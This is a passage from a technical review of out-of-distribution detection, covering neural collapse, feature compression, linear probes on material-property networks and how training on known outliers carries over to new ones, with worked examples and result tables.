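DINOv2 may have been trained on images similar to those in many of the out-of-domain test sets. Yang and colleagues therefore included chest X-rays as an out-of-domain test set for colon slides, reasoning that the network had not been trained on either medical domain. Detection using the pretrained features missed only 0.1% of the X-rays.

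The fixed threshold can cancel this advantage. It is set to cover 99% of training images, and the rock collection contains atypical images, including what appears to be a marble countertop, that push it far out. On this collection, the pretrained nearest-neighbour score alone missed 6.6% of out-of-domain inputs, but the filter followed by a nearest-neighbour detector missed 52.5%. Lowering the threshold to cover 98% of training images reduced this to 27.9% but caused more false alarms. Even when the training images are typical, the 99% setting flags about 1% of ID inputs before they reach the second detector.

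### How far classifiers compress

In *An Information Theoretical View for Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024) also argue that classification removes information that detection needs. Designers usually train on ID classes because they have no OOD data, and hope that the features will suit both tasks. Hu and colleagues conclude that this training can make the network over-confident on known classes and compress information relevant to detection. Their method reduces confidence by adjusting a temperature, and increases the mutual information between the features and potential OOD inputs. They report better detection without a loss of classification accuracy.

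Neither argument establishes how much an ordinary network compresses. Amjad and Geiger proved that a noiseless layer can carry infinite information about a continuous input, so a network is usually far from the literal minimum in the third premise. It is more practical to ask how much the features vary within each class, which is zero for a representation that contains only the class.

This extreme is part of neural collapse, a pattern first described in 2020. Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, list its four properties:

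1. Features from the same class concentrate at their class mean.
2. The class means, measured from the overall mean, have equal lengths and are separated by equal angles that are as wide as possible.
3. The final layer's weights line up with the class means.
4. The classifier assigns each input to the class with the nearest mean.

For three classes, the angles in the second property are 120 degrees. For 100 classes, they are 90.6 degrees.

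Harun and colleagues measure the first property with NC1, the ratio of the variance within classes to the variance between class means, divided by the number of classes. Lower values mean stronger collapse. For two classes with means −1 and 1 and a within-class variance of 0.25, the ratio is 0.25 and NC1 is 0.125.

An ordinary VGG17 image network trained on 100 ImageNet classes had an NC1 of 0.766, which is far from complete collapse. The variance within classes was about 77% of the variance between them, averaged over the 99 directions in which the class means can differ. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) also points out that collapse often appears on the training data but not on test data.

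### Better detection, worse transfer

A comparison of the layers of a VGG17 by Harun and colleagues suggests that compression towards class labels doesn't always harm OOD detection. Stronger collapse went with better detection (correlation 0.77) and worse transfer (correlation −0.60). They measured transfer by freezing the features, training a small classifier on a new data set and recording its errors. Later layers differ from earlier ones in more than their degree of collapse, so these correlations don't isolate its effect.

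Harun and colleagues then designed a network whose encoder produces features for transfer. Two further layers, called the projector, turn these into separate features for detection and classification. To encourage collapse, they fixed the projector's weights in the symmetrical arrangement of the second property and constrained its output vectors to length 1.

To prevent collapse, training penalises low entropy in the encoder's features, much as the entropy reward of Kappiyath and colleagues does. The penalty estimates the entropy from the distance between each feature and its nearest neighbour in a training batch:

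−(1/N) Σₙ ln(minᵢ≠ₙ ‖zₙ − zᵢ‖),

where N is the number of features in the batch and each feature vector has length 1. Halving every nearest-neighbour distance raises the penalty by ln 2 ≈ 0.69, which adds about 0.035 to the total loss at the weight of 0.05 that they chose.

The table gives averages over eight OOD data sets. Detection uses the energy score.

| Network | Features | NC1 | Detection, FPR95 | Transfer error |
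|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG17 | Ordinary network | 0.766 | 94.9% | 49.5% |
| VGG17 | New encoder | 2.175 | 87.6% | 41.9% |
| VGG17 | New projector | 0.393 | 65.1% | 66.4% |
| ResNet-18 | Ordinary network | 1.11 | 97.4% | 49.4% |
| ResNet-18 | New encoder | 1.762 | 86.2% | 47.7% |
| ResNet-18 | New projector | 0.341 | 69.7% | 63.1% |
| ViT-Tiny | Ordinary network | 2.467 | 90.2% | 52.7% |
| ViT-Tiny | New encoder | 5.769 | 90.9% | 52.6% |
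| ViT-Tiny | New projector | 2.748 | 83.2% | 63.5% |

In all three designs, the projector detects OOD inputs better than the encoder, and the encoder transfers better. But two of the ordinary networks do about as badly as guessing, and even the best projector misses 65.1% of OOD inputs and 99% of aircraft photographs.

Collapse alone doesn't explain the differences in detection. The ordinary VGG17 is more collapsed than the new encoder but detects worse. The projector of the ViT-Tiny, a small vision transformer, is slightly less collapsed than the ordinary ViT-Tiny but detects better. The clearest counterexample is the VGG17 projector with one layer instead of two, which was slightly more collapsed (NC1 of 0.375 instead of 0.393) but detected much worse (FPR95 of 87.4% instead of 65.1%).

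Other parts of the design also helped detection. The VGG17's FPR95 rose to 74.0% when the fixed projector was replaced with a trainable one, to 68.9% without length normalisation, and to 69.5% with batch normalisation in the encoder. The entropy penalty improved transfer by 2.7 percentage points and detection by 2.4, so some resistance to collapse in the encoder helped both tasks.

### When compression helps detection

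Compression can help a detector even though it never adds information about whether an input is ID or OOD. Suppose a feature has 512 independent components with standard deviation 1, and OOD inputs differ from ID inputs only by a shift of 5 in the first component. Scoring inputs by their distance from the ID mean gives an AUROC of about 71%, because random variation in the other 511 components obscures the shift. Keeping only the first component raises the AUROC above 99.9%, while removing only that component lowers it to 50%.

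This explains how the results of Harun and colleagues can agree with those on domain features. Harun and colleagues used ID data from 100 varied ImageNet classes, so features that distinguish those classes can also distinguish many unfamiliar objects. Collapse mostly removes variation within classes, which may be noise for the detector. In a narrow domain, differences between classes help little in telling whether an image comes from that domain, and compression may remove the feature directions that would help.

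In the domain experiments, fine-tuning DINOv2 improved the detection of withheld classes but worsened the detection of other domains. Class differences matter only for detecting withheld classes. In related experiments, *Dimensionality-Induced Information Loss of Outliers in Deep Neural Networks* links the increasing separation of ID and OOD inputs in deeper layers to the features' low intrinsic dimension.

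The effect of feature collapse also depends on which score the detector uses. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compared detectors on convolutional networks and vision transformers trained on four image collections. Scores based on class means or decision boundaries did better when features were more collapsed and better aligned with the final layer, while those based on gradients or the overall shape of the feature distribution did better when collapse was weaker.

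They used this pattern to choose detectors for a new network without any OOD data from it. They trained a predictor on VGG-13 networks to learn which detectors were competitive at each degree of collapse, then used it to shortlist detectors for ResNet-18 networks. The average shortfall from the best available detector was 55% to 80% smaller for the best detector on the shortlist than for the strongest fixed detector, but the designer still has to pick from the shortlist.

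They also tested compression directly by projecting the features onto the principal components of the training data. A single projection broadly improved detection on the convolutional networks, while fine-tuned vision transformers benefited from a separate projection for each predicted class. These projections use only ID data, so they aren't fitted to one collection of outliers. However, they can still remove a direction in which ID data barely varies and OOD data differs from it.

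### Lost information and unused information

A detector may be weak because its features lack the necessary information or because it fails to use that information. Training a classifier, called a probe, on labelled ID and OOD features can help tell these cases apart. If the probe succeeds on held-out examples, the features must contain a usable difference. The probe is not itself a usable detector, because its training requires examples of the OOD data it must detect.

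Li and colleagues trained such linear probes on four ImageNet networks. On difficult OOD datasets, even the probes could not cleanly separate OOD from in-distribution inputs, so part of the error came from the features. But on the two vision transformers, irrelevant directions accounted for nearly all the difference in performance between the Mahalanobis score and the probe. Compression could remove this part of the error if the designer knew which directions to keep.

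In *MOOD*, Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng (2026) applied the same test to networks that predict material properties. They withheld groups of materials, such as oxides or cubic crystals, and tried 15 detectors on the frozen features. Across 264 combinations of property, network and withheld group, every detector's median AUROC was within one percentage point of chance.

The probes revealed different causes for different properties. The table gives the average AUROC for each.

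| Property the network predicts | Linear probe | Mean of 15 detectors | Best detector overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refractive index | 59.9% | 52.2% | 56.9% |
| Shear modulus | 60.0% | 52.4% | 56.0% |
| Bulk modulus | 49.4% | 50.4% | 50.5% |
| Formation energy | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.2% |
| Phonon frequency | 49.9% | 50.2% | 50.6% |

For refractive index and shear modulus, the features contain some information that the typical detector misses. Yu and colleagues call these detector failures "method bottlenecks" because a probe beats the average detector by more than 5 points. The probe beats the best detector by only 3 or 4 points, so these cases would be mixed under that stricter comparison. The averages also hide large differences between withheld groups, since some probes score close to 100% and many score near chance.

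For the other three properties, neither probes nor detectors found a difference. The encoder is responsible, since the materials differed substantially in chemical composition before the network processed them. Yu and colleagues suggest that predicting bulk modulus requires only coarse quantities such as bond stiffness and density, so training does little to make the network preserve composition or symmetry. The explanation is the same as for domain features, although these networks predict numbers instead of classes. A more complex probe might still find information that linear probes and small neural networks missed.

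Some of this lost information may not matter for the network's predictions. Only 153 of the 264 combinations had larger prediction errors on OOD materials than on ID ones. Among these, detectors based on distance or density did better when the increase in error was larger, but they failed to flag most unreliable predictions. On the measure Yu and colleagues used, where 1 is a perfect ranking of predictions by error and 0 is a random ranking, the detectors averaged between 0.14 and 0.37.

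### From known outliers to new ones

A network trained on outliers learns which differences to keep, but those differences may not help it detect other outliers, as in the principal-component experiment by Li and colleagues. They also argue that training a classifier on outliers doesn't resolve the mismatch between classification and detection.

Training on known outliers can still help a network detect new ones. In Liu and colleagues' energy-based experiments, fine-tuning on small web images greatly improved average detection on six other OOD datasets. This doesn't contradict the experiment on principal components, because that experiment discarded most directions, while fine-tuning changed the whole network.

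The 512-component example shows when the benefit carries over. Suppose a linear detector learns the direction in which the known outliers differ from ID data, and new outliers differ by the same distance of 5 in another direction. Its AUROC depends on the angle between the two directions:

| Angle between known and new outliers | AUROC on new outliers |
|---|---|
| 0° | 99.98% |
| 60° | 96.1% |
| 90° | 50% |
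| 120° | 3.9% |

The distance score, which uses no outliers, has an AUROC of about 71% whatever the direction. Learning from known outliers therefore works better than the distance score only when the angle is below about 81 degrees. At 120 degrees, the detector ranks nearly all the new outliers as more in-distribution than ID inputs.

Two random directions in 512 dimensions are almost always within a few degrees of a right angle, so a detector trained on outliers that differ from ID data along one would be close to useless for outliers that differ along the other. But real outliers need not differ from ID data in random directions. Several collections of natural photographs may differ from it in similar ways, which a network can learn from just one of them. This could explain why energy-based fine-tuning works.

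Testing this requires at least two unrelated outlier collections. The designer trains one detector with the first collection and another without it, then compares both on the second. In the domain experiments, Yang and colleagues used Tiny ImageNet validation images to choose detector settings and included Tiny ImageNet among their out-of-domain test sets, which is a mild form of the overlap in the OpenOOD tests.
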